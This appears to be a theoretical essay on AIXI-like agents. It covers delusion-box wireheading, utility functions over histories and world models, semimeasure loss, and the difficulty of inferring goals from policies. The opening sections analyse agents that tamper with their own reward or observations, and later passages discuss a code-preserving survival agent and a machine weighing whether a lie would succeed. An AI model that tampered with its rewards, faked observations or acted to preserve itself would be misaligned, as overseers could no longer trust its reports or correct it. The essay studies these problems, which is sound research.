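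Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent can use a box to set its own reward to 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability that the agent's mixture assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward without using it. Using the box is worth more than P, and leaving it alone is worth less than P · r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. This threshold is 2/3 if the average reward without the box is 0.5, and about 0.91 if it is 0.9.

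Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and this utility halves with each cycle of delay. If three observations are enough to satisfy the goal, but bringing them about in the inner environment takes ten actions, then faking them is better once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is below one per cent. A third agent gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to output a predictable sequence. These two agents have to replace their observations and can then no longer observe the inner environment, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only the reward.

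The same thing happens in the two-lever game if one adds a box that lets the agent set the percept to 1 with each pull. If utility is the sum of the displayed rewards, a policy that always uses the box gets 2 in either world, whichever levers it pulls. The switcher, which was the best policy without the box, gets only 1.6.

### From histories to world models

A utility function over histories can penalise the agent for using the box, because a history contains the agent's actions, including any program it sends to the box. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, credits this idea to Anja, whose post *universal agents and utility functions* replaced the reward sum with a single utility value for the whole sequence of actions and observations. In the two-lever game, such a function could give 0 to every history in which the agent used the box, which would make the switcher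 the best policy again.

Mennen does not think that a utility function over histories solves the problem, because it still depends only on what the agent does and perceives. The designer has to identify every action that amounts to tampering, and the agent would exploit any that the designer missed. He instead proposes a utility function U(q, a₁…aₘ), where q is the program that the world runs on and a₁…aₘ are the agent's actions. AIXI's formula already contains a sum over environment programs, so he moves the sum of rewards inside that sum and replaces the rewards with U. Two worlds can then have different utilities even if they send the agent the same percepts. To define U, however, the designer needs a way to determine what happens in an arbitrary program and how desirable it is.

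In the two-lever game, U could count how often the agent pulls the lever that actually wins in its world, whatever the percept shows. If the agent uses the box on the first pull, it does not find out which world it is in, so its best plan is to pull L twice, for an expected utility of 0.6 · 2 = 1.2. If it leaves the box off, it finds out and can expect 1.6. On the second pull the box makes no difference, because there is nothing left to learn.

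With a finite lifetime, one can translate Mennen's function back into a utility over histories. For each complete history h, take the average of U over all the programs that fit h, weighted by the prior:

ū(h) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, a₁…aₘ) / Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Every policy has the same expected utility under ū as under U, because the policy cannot respond to differences between programs that produce the same history. For example, if the agent pulled L twice with the box on, ū is 1.2. A history-based utility could therefore select any policy that Mennen's proposal selects. But the proposal lets the designer describe the goal in terms of the world, without first working out what each history implies about it.

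Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a version that an agent could in principle compute. The agent first infers a model from its history, choosing the program q₀ that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q), where ρ is the prior. This program is stochastic and has internal states. Writing z for a sequence of those states, the utility of the history is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z),

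with the sum running over all z. The designer cannot refer to the model's variables in advance because the agent has yet to learn them. Instead, the designer gives a specification for the agent to match against the model, such as the name, description and pictures of a person whose health should count. Until the model is ready, the agent follows a separate utility function that makes it learn. If the specification matches nothing in the model, the agent fails or keeps looking.

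Hibbard tests the idea on two small environments. The first has three on–off variables that normally cycle through seven configurations, with a one per cent chance that any step is irregular. The agent sees two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can overwrite both observations, but it leaves them alone because overwriting them would not help it match the third variable and would hide the irregular steps it needs to know about. In the second environment, the agent must predict a variable that may change every fourth step. It is right 87.5 per cent of the time if it keeps watching and half the time if it deludes itself.

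In both examples, faking an observation destroys information that the agent needs. Hibbard notes that this protection disappears if the environment is deterministic and the agent has already learned it, as on the second pull above. He gives only these two examples and does not prove a general theorem. The approach also depends on a good model, although he argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that a bad model causes simpler disasters, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may get shot.

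Hibbard's utility is still a function of the history, since the agent infers both the model and its states from actions and observations. He sees no conflict with the delusion-box arguments, which concern utilities defined on observations alone.

### Knowledge as utility

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposes an agent that needs no external rewards because its goal is to explore its world. In the version Ring and Orseau use, the utility of a history h is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments that fit h. The agent therefore acts to rule out environments with as much total prior weight as it can.

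The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one of Ring and Orseau's four agents that does not keep using the delusion box. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explains that an agent already knows whatever it would insert into its own observations, so inserting it adds no knowledge. He suspects that knowledge may be the only non-trivial utility that an agent cannot fake. Hibbard's examples suggest that a utility based on something other than knowledge can at least make faking unattractive.

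"Knowledge" needs a careful definition if the environment is noisy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, distinguishes entropy-seeking agents, which maximise the unpredictability of their percepts, from information-seeking agents, which maximise what they expect to learn about the environment. The two would behave differently if the two-lever game had a third lever, N, that showed 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss in both worlds. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two worlds, a first pull of L would resolve about 0.97 bits of uncertainty about which world is the true one. A pull of N would yield one bit of entropy but no information about the world. The entropy-seeking agent would therefore pull N twice, while the information-seeking agent would pull L or R at least once. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013)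 shows that noise does not count as information for the information-seeking agent, which also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

None of these definitions requires the agent to contain any knowledge. The theorist uses the history and the prior to calculate ρ(h) and the information gained. If a stored table pulls L and then follows the percept, it scores as much as a program that updates its beliefs, although nothing in the table changes.

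### Two programs with one history

Suppose someone asks a machine whether it broke a vase, and it truthfully answers "yes". One program gives this answer after estimating the chance that a lie would succeed and finding that the truth has a slightly higher expected reward. Another program looks up the fault record and reports it without considering a lie. The question and answer are the same in both cases, so the history is the same. Any utility function over histories therefore assigns both cases the same utility, even though a person might prefer the machine running the second program.

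If the calculating program would never lie, whatever the history, both programs compute the same policy and have equal value in every environment. If it would lie when detection is unlikely, the policies differ, and a utility function that penalises lies can give the calculating program a lower value. The penalty applies only to histories that contain a lie, so a program that considers lying but tells the truth incurs none. The penalty affects the program's value only if histories that contain a lie have positive probability.

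A defender of the policy view could reply that people dislike the calculating machine because of what it might say on other occasions, and the policy specifies what the machine would say then. I find this convincing for many practical worries about honesty. The reply does not answer someone who thinks motives matter in themselves, or who would object to the calculation even if it could never end in a lie.

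A utility function over histories also cannot directly express a preference about the effort of thinking, because a history records the cycles and not the time within them. Idle computation steps do not appear in the history unless the delay affects a percept.

Utility also depends on the agent's own continuation only through what the history records. An engineer could replace the agent's program between two cycles with another that computes the same policy, and the history would not change. Ring and Orseau describe a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in every cycle in which its code matches the original. This works because they make the code part of the environment and include it in each percept. In one of their environments, one action deletes the code for one step, after which the environment restores it. The agent loses utility because the percept shows the deletion. If the environment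 deleted and restored the code between two percepts, the utility would stay the same.

One could likewise put a record of the machine's reasoning into the percept, but two programs with the same policy would then receive different percepts, so the environment would no longer respond to actions alone. If the machine prints its reasoning as part of its action, the utility function can assess the printed text, but a program can print the text without having done the reasoning. Mennen's world programs do not help, because the agent's program is not part of them and his function receives only the agent's actions. A utility defined on the machine's own states, like the one in the comment on *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility*, can distinguish the two answers about the vase, but the agent is then a program rather than a policy.

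### Wyeth and Hutter's definition

Wyeth and Hutter turn these proposals into a general definition. Their utility function u assigns a non-negative number to every history, finite or infinite. AIXI is then the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal mixture, and the original reward sum is one possible choice of u.

Requiring the utility function u to be continuous guarantees that a best policy exists. Continuity means that, for any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities still possible after its first n cycles both approach the utility of that history as n grows. A discounted sum of rewards satisfies this condition. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward in cycle t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, the rewards after cycle n can change the total by at most 2⁻ⁿ.

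Their example without a best policy, in which first using action 1 in cycle t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, violates the condition only at histories where the agent never takes action 1. These histories have a utility of 0, but after any number of cycles without action 1, the agent can still achieve utilities arbitrarily close to 1, so the highest available utility never falls towards 0. Discounting the reward by 2⁻ᵗ makes the utility continuous, and cycle 2 is then the best time to take action 1.

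Mennen found the same difficulty in 2012, with an almost identical example, and proposed a similar condition on sequences of actions. For those who reject the condition, he suggested choosing a tiny margin, picking any policy within that margin of the best achievable value, and following it forever. Wyeth and Hutter's existence proof uses the compactness of the space of histories. Roughly, any sequence of better and better policies has a subsequence that converges to a single policy, and continuity makes that policy's value the limit of the subsequence's values.

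Continuity is sufficient for a best policy to exist, but not necessary. A utility function that assigns 1 to pulling L infinitely often and 0 otherwise is discontinuous, yet always pulling L is optimal. Continuity also rules out unbounded utility in this setting, where the sets of actions and percepts are finite, so de Blanc's infinite sums cannot arise. If u had no upper bound, every finite part of some infinite history could be continued in ways that give arbitrarily high utility, and u would be discontinuous at that infinite history.

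### Histories that stop

The definition covers finite histories because the universal mixture is a semimeasure. Some of its programs stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify them all and remove them. At a history h, the semimeasure loss is the weight of h minus the total weight of its continuations by one cycle:

L(h) = ν(h) − Σ ν(h followed by one more cycle).

Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories fits this picture, and that it gives the finite history h the probability L(h). A utility function defined only on infinite histories therefore assigns no utility to some outcomes that have positive probability. This problem is easy to miss when utility is a sum of rewards, because one can always add up the rewards received so far.

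One solution is to treat the loss as death and assign a utility to every history that stops. For the reward sum, that utility is the total so far. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent's values are then the same as if it entered a permanent state with a reward of 0. Shifting every reward by a constant can therefore change what the agent does. Suppose an agent can get 0.5 in every cycle or end the interaction. It continues, because 0.5 is more than 0. If one subtracts 1 from every reward, continuing gives −0.5 per cycle and ending still gives 0, so the agent ends the interaction. In a theory with ordinary probabilities, this subtraction would not affect the ranking of policies. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that, if rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

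Survival also lowers an agent's estimate of its risk of death. Suppose one environment stops with probability 1/2 in each cycle, and another is safe but otherwise identical. Each cycle the agent survives halves the weight of the risky environment relative to the safe one, so after ten cycles the ratio has fallen by a factor of 1,024. A stop would be evidence for the risky environment, but the agent could not act on it. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its risk along its actual course of action goes to zero, even if the true risk does not. The estimate can remain high for actions the agent avoids, such as jumping off a cliff, because it gets no evidence about whether it would survive them.

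Wyeth and Hutter suggest a different reading, in which a program that stops producing percepts has only stopped making predictions. The lost weight then represents ignorance about how the history continues. The semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, rather than a single distribution. This set contains every distribution on infinite histories that gives each event at least as much weight as the semimeasure does. The distributions differ in how they divide the lost weight among possible continuations.

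A decision rule for credal sets has to produce one number from many expectations. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility function is

∮ u dν = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

For each level b, ν(u ≥ b) is the weight that the semimeasure guarantees to histories with a utility of at least b. This includes weight lost at a history h only if every infinite continuation of h has a utility of at least b. The formula gives the usual expected utility when ν is an ordinary probability measure, and the lowest expected utility in the credal set when ν is a semimeasure of this kind.

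For example, suppose a policy leads to a utility of 3 with weight 0.5 and a utility of 1 with weight 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is lost before the first percept, and no infinite history has a utility below 1. The levels from 0 to 1 contribute 1 to the Choquet integral, since every infinite history reaches them. The levels from 1 to 3 contribute 2 · 0.5 = 1, so the integral is 2. Giving the lost weight the lowest possible utility yields the same value, 0.5 · 3 + 0.3 · 1 + 0.2 · 1 = 2. If stopping means death with a utility of 0, the value is 1.8. The most optimistic distribution in the credal set gives 2.4.

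### The perilous environment

The two readings can lead to different policies. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2. Each time the agent takes action 2, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of stopping before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ.

Always taking action 1 carries no risk and has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always takes action 2, it receives the reward in cycle t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, which contributes 2 · 2⁻ᵗ · 2⁻ᵗ to the value. If stopping means death, the total is 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so action 1 is better.

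Wyeth and Hutter remark that the Choquet integral for action 2 is higher than 2/3, because the possible rewards do not include 0. They do not give the figure, but one can calculate it from their definitions. The interaction stops after exactly t rewards with probability 2^(−(t+1)), where t can be 0. By then the agent has collected 2 − 2^(1−t). In the worst continuation every later reward is 1, which adds 2⁻ᵗ and brings the total to 2 − 2⁻ᵗ. The Choquet integral is therefore

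½ · 1 + ¼ · 1.5 + ⅛ · 1.75 + … = Σ 2^(−(t+1)) · (2 − 2⁻ᵗ) = 2 − 2/3 = 4/3.

Always taking action 2 is now worth more than always taking action 1, so the preference reverses.

The result depends on the set of possible rewards. If that set also includes 0, the worst continuation is all zeros, and the value of action 2 falls back to 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that when rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the standard value. Another option is Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the next percept to sum to one, leaving no probability of stopping.

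| Treatment of a stopped history | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Choquet integral, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Choquet integral, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

Awkwardly for the Choquet approach, the choice between the two actions can depend on a reward of 0, which this environment never gives. The approach takes the worst case over every sequence of actions and percepts that the notation allows, including those that this policy and environment could not produce together.

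Under the Choquet approach, if the utility function is continuous and a program can approximate it from below, the same is true of the value. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards can be negative. This advantage of the Choquet approach does not directly improve the known approximations to AIXI, which need only a weaker property. The death interpretation is more flexible, since it lets the theorist give a stopped history any utility, even one higher than that of every continuation, while a Choquet integral always uses the worst continuation.

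Wyeth and Hutter leave the choice open but concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. A better-founded normalisation might be preferable to both options. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows a related difficulty for knowledge-seeking agents, which without normalisation may fail to seek knowledge in deterministic environments that can stop.

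Even under the death interpretation, a finite history records only that the percepts stopped. Somebody may have deleted the agent's program, or the program may still be running and waiting for input. The history is the same in both cases, so the utility is too.

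## Inferring a utility function from a policy

Given a prior and a utility function, one can work out which policy is best. The inverse problem is to infer what an agent is trying to achieve from its policy alone. On the view that an agent is its policy, the policy must determine any utility function the agent has of its own.

### The trivial utility function

Every deterministic policy π is optimal for at least one utility function:

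u_π(h) = 1 if every action in h is the action that π would take, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever percepts it receives, and no policy can get more. So π is optimal in every environment and under every prior. Even Steady, which always pulls L, is an ideal agent if utility is 1 for pulling L twice and 0 for anything else.

Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition excludes u_π for infinite histories, because one wrong action, however late, can lower the utility from 1 to 0. A utility function that adds 2⁻ᵗ for each cycle t in which the action matches π's is continuous and has the same best policy. It also keeps π the best policy after a wrong action, when u_π would be 0 whatever the agent did next.

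Vanessa Kosoy raises this construction in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). It is an obstacle to what she calls descriptive agent theory, which would identify agents and their goals without first assuming a utility function. A utility function that assigns 0 to every history causes a similar problem, since it makes every policy optimal. Knowing that a policy maximises some utility function therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other policy.

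### Planners and reward functions

If the agent is a person, the observer cannot even assume that the policy is optimal, because people make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore splits a policy into a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

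Their observer already knows the complete policy and the environment. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, watching an optimal agent in more environments can remove some of the ambiguity. More environments cannot reduce the ambiguity here, because the policy already specifies the agent's response to every history.

For any policy π, every reward function has a compatible planner, namely the one that returns π regardless of the reward function. The policy alone therefore excludes no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three compatible pairs of planner and reward function as degenerate. The first combines this planner with a reward of 0 everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to the action π would take and 0 to the rest.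 R_π is the trivial utility function rewritten as a reward. The third combines −R_π with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The same reversal works on any pair (p, R). Let −p be the planner that maps R to the policy that p produces for −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R) but has the opposite goal.

The switcher's table in the two-lever game has at least five explanations. The third row of the list below uses two new worlds. In world C, L gives reward in the first cycle and R in the second. In world D, R gives reward in the first cycle and L in the second.

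| Planner | Utility | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises | Sum of rewards | 0.6 on A, 0.4 on B |
| Minimises | Minus the sum of rewards | 0.6 on A, 0.4 on B |
| Maximises | Minus the sum of rewards | 0.4 on C, 0.6 on D |
| Maximises | One point for each action that matches the table | Any |
| Always returns this table | 0 | Any |

An agent that fits the third row dislikes rewards and expects the levers to alternate. It starts with L because L is less likely to pay. If L pays anyway, the world is C, so L will not pay again and the agent stays with it. If L does not pay, the world is D, so R will not pay next and the agent moves to it. Working through the remaining histories gives the switcher's five letters. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a known environment, so they do not vary the prior, and they would count false beliefs as part of the planner.

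Even for a known maximiser of rewards in worlds A and B, any weight of A above one half fits the table, as before.

Reading the program would distinguish a calculation from a stored table, but it would do little to confirm or rule out the reversed pair, because minimising costs and maximising rewards are the same activity in different notation. The sign matters when somebody takes the reward function out of the pair and gives it to another planner. Suppose a helper attributes "minus the sum of rewards" to the switcher and maximises that on the switcher's behalf, with the original prior. The helper starts with R, switches away if R gives a reward, and stays if it does not. This policy has an expected reward of 0.4, the lowest of the eight distinguishable policies.

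Armstrong and Mindermann's worry is about such a helper. They borrow a theorem about corrupted reward signals to show how bad the outcome can be. If the helper knows nothing about the true reward function, then for any policy it follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. (Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable value.)

### Why simplicity does not help

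Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple hypotheses does not eliminate the degenerate pairs, even though these pairs look contrived. Results of this kind usually matter little under such a preference, though, which the universal prior applies to environments. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

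Applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation. Any compatible pair therefore yields the policy with a few extra lines of code:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

In the other direction, a few lines of code turn the policy into each degenerate pair, for example

K(greedy planner, R_π) ≤ K(π) + c′.

Together, the inequalities imply that every degenerate pair is at most a constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs also changes a pair's complexity by at most a constant, so the intended pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

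This holds even for a long game, where the table is enormous and the goal is short. With ten cycles, the two-lever table has 349,525 rows, but a short program can generate all of them by updating on the percepts and maximising expected reward, so the complexity of the table is also small. The degenerate explanation can use the same program, running the intended explanation to find the next action and then giving a reward for taking it. It therefore compresses the behaviour about as well as the intended explanation does.

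The constants depend on the programming language. The argument fails in a language built so that the intended pair has the one-character code "0". Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, meaning one in which operations such as changing a sign or taking a maximum take little code.

They also conjecture that for humans the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of a person must specify the size of each bias and how it differs between cases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also depend on whose judgement of rationality it follows, since these judgements vary between cultures and even in one person over time. This part of the argument is qualitative, and it is weak for an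 ideal agent like the switcher, whose intended planner is short, because the intended and degenerate pairs are then almost equally simple.

People nonetheless attribute goals to each other, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not get these beliefs from observation. To evaluate a method of inferring goals, we therefore need to know which assumptions it adds to the policy.

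### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adds a set of candidate goals and a competing explanation. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between the physical stance, which predicts a system from its mechanism, and the intentional stance, which predicts it from beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is about as easy to describe with a rule as with a goal. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without search. Describing it mechanically takes a long list of weights, while "it wants to win" is a short description.

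In their formal version, a device is simply a stochastic policy. An agent description consists of a utility function, an environment, and an error rate ε. It predicts the best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer forms a weighted mixture M_d of devices and another mixture M_g of agents, gives each a prior probability of one half, and applies Bayes' rule to the observed trajectory:

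P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where each M stands for the probability that the mixture assigns to the outputs, given the inputs.

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle moving around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one per balloon. The devices reacted only to the type of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability each mixture assigned to the moves, so a lower number means a better fit.

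| Behaviour | Devices | Agents | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

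The fifth result depended on including agent descriptions that can change goals midway. Without them, the figure for the agent descriptions was 92.14, and the device description would have been preferred. An observer may therefore classify a system as a device only because they did not consider the right kind of agent.

The trivial utility function caused no difficulty in the grid because it was not among the four goals. The two-lever game shows what happens when it is included. Suppose the devices are the 32 tables with equal weights, and the agent descriptions are "maximises rewards" and "minimises rewards", without errors and with the usual prior over worlds. After the history L1L1, the two pulls have probability 8/32 = 1/4 under the device mixture. They have probability 1/2 under the agent mixture, because the maximiser would certainly have made them and the minimiser would have started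 with R. The probability that the player is an agent is therefore (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. If the two goals are replaced with the 32 trivial ones, each of which rewards the player for following one table, the two mixtures become identical, and the probability that the player is an agent stays at 1/2 whatever the player does.

A universal prior brings back the trivial goals. Orseau and colleagues note that a universal mixture of devices contains an interpreter that can run any agent description, so the shortest device description of a behaviour is never longer than its agent description plus the interpreter. If the mixture of goals is also universal and allows agents that make no errors, it contains the trivial goal of every computable deterministic device. The two mixtures then assign such a device's behaviour probabilities within a constant factor of each other, so even an endless trajectory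 cannot settle whether it came from an agent or a device.

For the devices, the paper suggests the speed prior, which also penalizes computing time. A device that imitates a planner is then penalized for the time it spends planning. But the agent descriptions still have no penalty for planning time, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, the paper suggests squaring the penalty on utility functions, from 2^(−ℓ(u)) to 2^(−2ℓ(u)), where ℓ(u) is the length of u. This also works against the trivial goal, which is about as long as the policy. The exponent in its penalty is now about double the policy's, so the plain device is favored unless it is slow to run. The factor of two is a choice, however, and the paper describes the resulting probability as subjective.

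### Counting the policies that do as well

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes looking for the simplest computable utility function that a behaviour already optimises. This criterion alone is unhelpful, because every behaviour optimises the constant function, which is extremely simple. The criterion also needs a measure of how hard the optimisation was.

Kosoy's definition supplies one. *PreDCA*, a blog post that summarises a talk of hers, gives it as

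g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well as π on U).

The probability of a utility function U is then proportional to 2^(g − K(U)). Besides the policy, the definition uses a distribution over alternative policies and a penalty for complex goals. It also assumes that what an agent does unusually well is what it wants. In Kosoy and Appel's version, from *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the agent is a program that a physical universe may be running, but the calculation can also be applied to the levers.

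Suppose a coin toss fills each row of the random table. When utility is the sum of rewards, one in eight distinguishable policies does at least as well as the switcher, so g is 3 bits. When utility is constant, all policies do equally well, so g is 0. When utility is minus the sum of rewards, g is also 0, because the switcher has the worst score and every policy does at least as well. The definition thus rules out the reversed pair, because it no longer allows a minimising planner.

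It does not yet remove the trivial utility. Only one policy in eight does as well as the switcher on u_π too, so g is again 3 bits and the result depends entirely on K(U). This goes wrong for simple policies. In a game extended to 1,000 cycles, Steady can reach 1,999 rows of its table in the two worlds. Under the utility "1 for always pulling L", a random table does as well as Steady only if it holds L in all of those rows, so g is 1,999 bits. This utility function takes only a few dozen bits to describe, so a player that does nothing except pull L would count as a formidable agent.

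*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* avoids this by comparing complexities instead of tossing coins. For a known prior over environments, the measure is

g(π) = max over U of [min K(π′) − K(U)],

where π′ ranges over the policies with at least as much expected utility as π. The first term is the length of the shortest program that performs as well. For the trivial utility, π itself performs as well, so this term is at most K(π). In its continuous form, the trivial utility also contains the whole policy, which one can recover by checking which action it rewards after each history. K(U) is therefore at least about K(π), and the difference is at most a small constant. Steady's score falls to almost nothing because the program for always pulling L is so short. The measure escapes the trivial utility, and it is the basis of Kosoy's disagreement with Armstrong and Mindermann.

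*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* interprets g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI's score is infinite, since no computable policy does as well. But many strong computable players get low scores. For example, a short program can play Go perfectly by searching every possible game, although it would never finish in practice. The shortest perfect policy is therefore hardly more complex than the rules of Go, and g is small. Kosoy expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that takes computing resources into account. Under such a measure, exhaustive search would require too much computation, and doing as well as AlphaGo would need something like its long list of weights. The policy would again be much more complex than its goal. Deciding how agentic a policy is would then require choosing how heavily to penalize computation, and the policy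 does not determine that choice.

The definition can still infer the wrong utility function when an agent makes systematic mistakes. Suppose a player wants rewards but wrongly believes that a lever that has just given a reward is used up. The player pulls L, switches levers if it gives a reward, and otherwise stays with L. In worlds A and B this policy has an expected reward of 0.6, and seven of the eight policies do at least as well, which gives 0.19 bits with coin-toss alternatives. If the utility function is instead minus the sum of rewards, only two policies do at least as well, which gives 2 bits. Under the definition, the player therefore dislikes rewards. The full version of Kosoy's measure also searches over priors. A prior on the alternating worlds C and D makes the player a perfect seeker of rewards, while a heavier weight on world B makes the same player a perfect avoider of them.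 The choice between these two readings then depends on which prior is simpler.

Kosoy does not expect every policy to have a unique utility function, since there is no canonical way to ascribe one to a rock. She conjectured that, for ideal agents, if one policy is AIXI for two utility functions under the same prior, those functions must agree locally, up to rescaling. She later marked this form of the conjecture as false, but thinks other versions may hold.

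### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a utility function predicts a policy. A utility function yields predictions only when combined with an assumption about how well the agent pursues it. They therefore consider every attainable expected utility and, for each, take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that achieves exactly that utility. The goal-directedness of π with respect to U is the accuracy of whichever of these maximum-entropy policies best predicts π's actions.

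In the two-lever game, one can measure accuracy in bits gained over guessing each pull with a coin toss, so the maximum for the two pulls is 2. If U is the sum of rewards, only the switcher's behaviour attains the highest possible utility, 1.6. A policy with that utility therefore predicts both of the switcher's pulls with certainty, and the switcher scores 2 bits. Steady scores about 0.11 bits, because the maximum-entropy policy that best predicts its pulls starts with L 54 per cent of the time and afterwards pulls the winning lever 69 per cent of the time. A player that tosses a coin for each pull scores 0.

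Steady's low score fits the intuition of MacDermott and colleagues that the measure shows how far success at a goal could be an accident. But the low score applies only to that goal. Steady scores the full 2 bits with respect to "1 for pulling L twice", and every deterministic policy likewise gets a full score for a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. The observer can avoid this trivial result only by leaving such utility functions out of the candidates.

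The paper offers versions for a known utility function, for a class of candidate functions, and for all functions of a chosen set of variables. Choosing variables can exclude utilities that refer directly to the agent's actions, but many others remain. Suppose utility may depend only on the two percepts. A function that doesn't refer to L can still make Steady the unique best policy, with an expected utility of 0.96, by assigning 1 to two rewards, 0.9 to no rewards and 0 to any mix.

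*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also does not rule out the reversed goal, because it considers maximum-entropy policies at every attainable utility, including the lowest. A player that collects as few rewards as possible therefore scores 2 bits with respect to the sum of rewards. The score shows that rewards explain the player's behaviour, but not whether the player seeks or avoids them. An observer can infer the direction from the utility level of the best-fitting policy, but only by assuming, as Kosoy's definition does, that agents pursue what they achieve.

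*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also finds demarcation problems in methods that look for goals in a system's internal states, so inferring goals from the program instead of the policy would not automatically help. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* makes the narrower claim that an agent that explicitly maximises a stated utility function has a well-defined final goal, but that it is unclear what the final goals of a mouse brain would be.

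Some theoretical agents are defined without a utility function. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) replaces reward maximisation with a universal mixture over programs that generate complete histories. The agent treats its own actions as interventions, not as evidence, so only percepts change its beliefs. An observer could still fit a utility function to the resulting policy, and a good fit would be useful for prediction, even though nobody built that function into the agent.

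A policy specifies an action for each history, but it does not specify a utility function. An observer can assign it one only relative to a set of candidates, a penalty for complexity and an assumption about the agent's competence. For some policies, many reasonable choices of these may give the same utility function, and calling it the agent's goal is then harmless. The switcher is too small for this, because its five letters fit an agent that seeks rewards and one that avoids them equally well. The observer can choose between the two only by relying on an opinion about how levers behave.

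### What a general policy reveals about the world

Beliefs are sometimes easier to recover than goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) takes an agent's goals as given and infers its model of the environment (its world model) from its policy. The paper compares this with the older problems of planning, which finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a goal from a policy and a world model.

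*General agents contain world models* considers a goal-conditioned policy, which receives a goal as an additional input, acting in a fully observed Markov process. The agent need not be perfect, but its regret must stay below a bound on a large set of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a desired state. Under these assumptions, the paper gives algorithms that extract an approximate model of the environment from the policy. Better performance, or success at more complex goals, requires a more accurate model.

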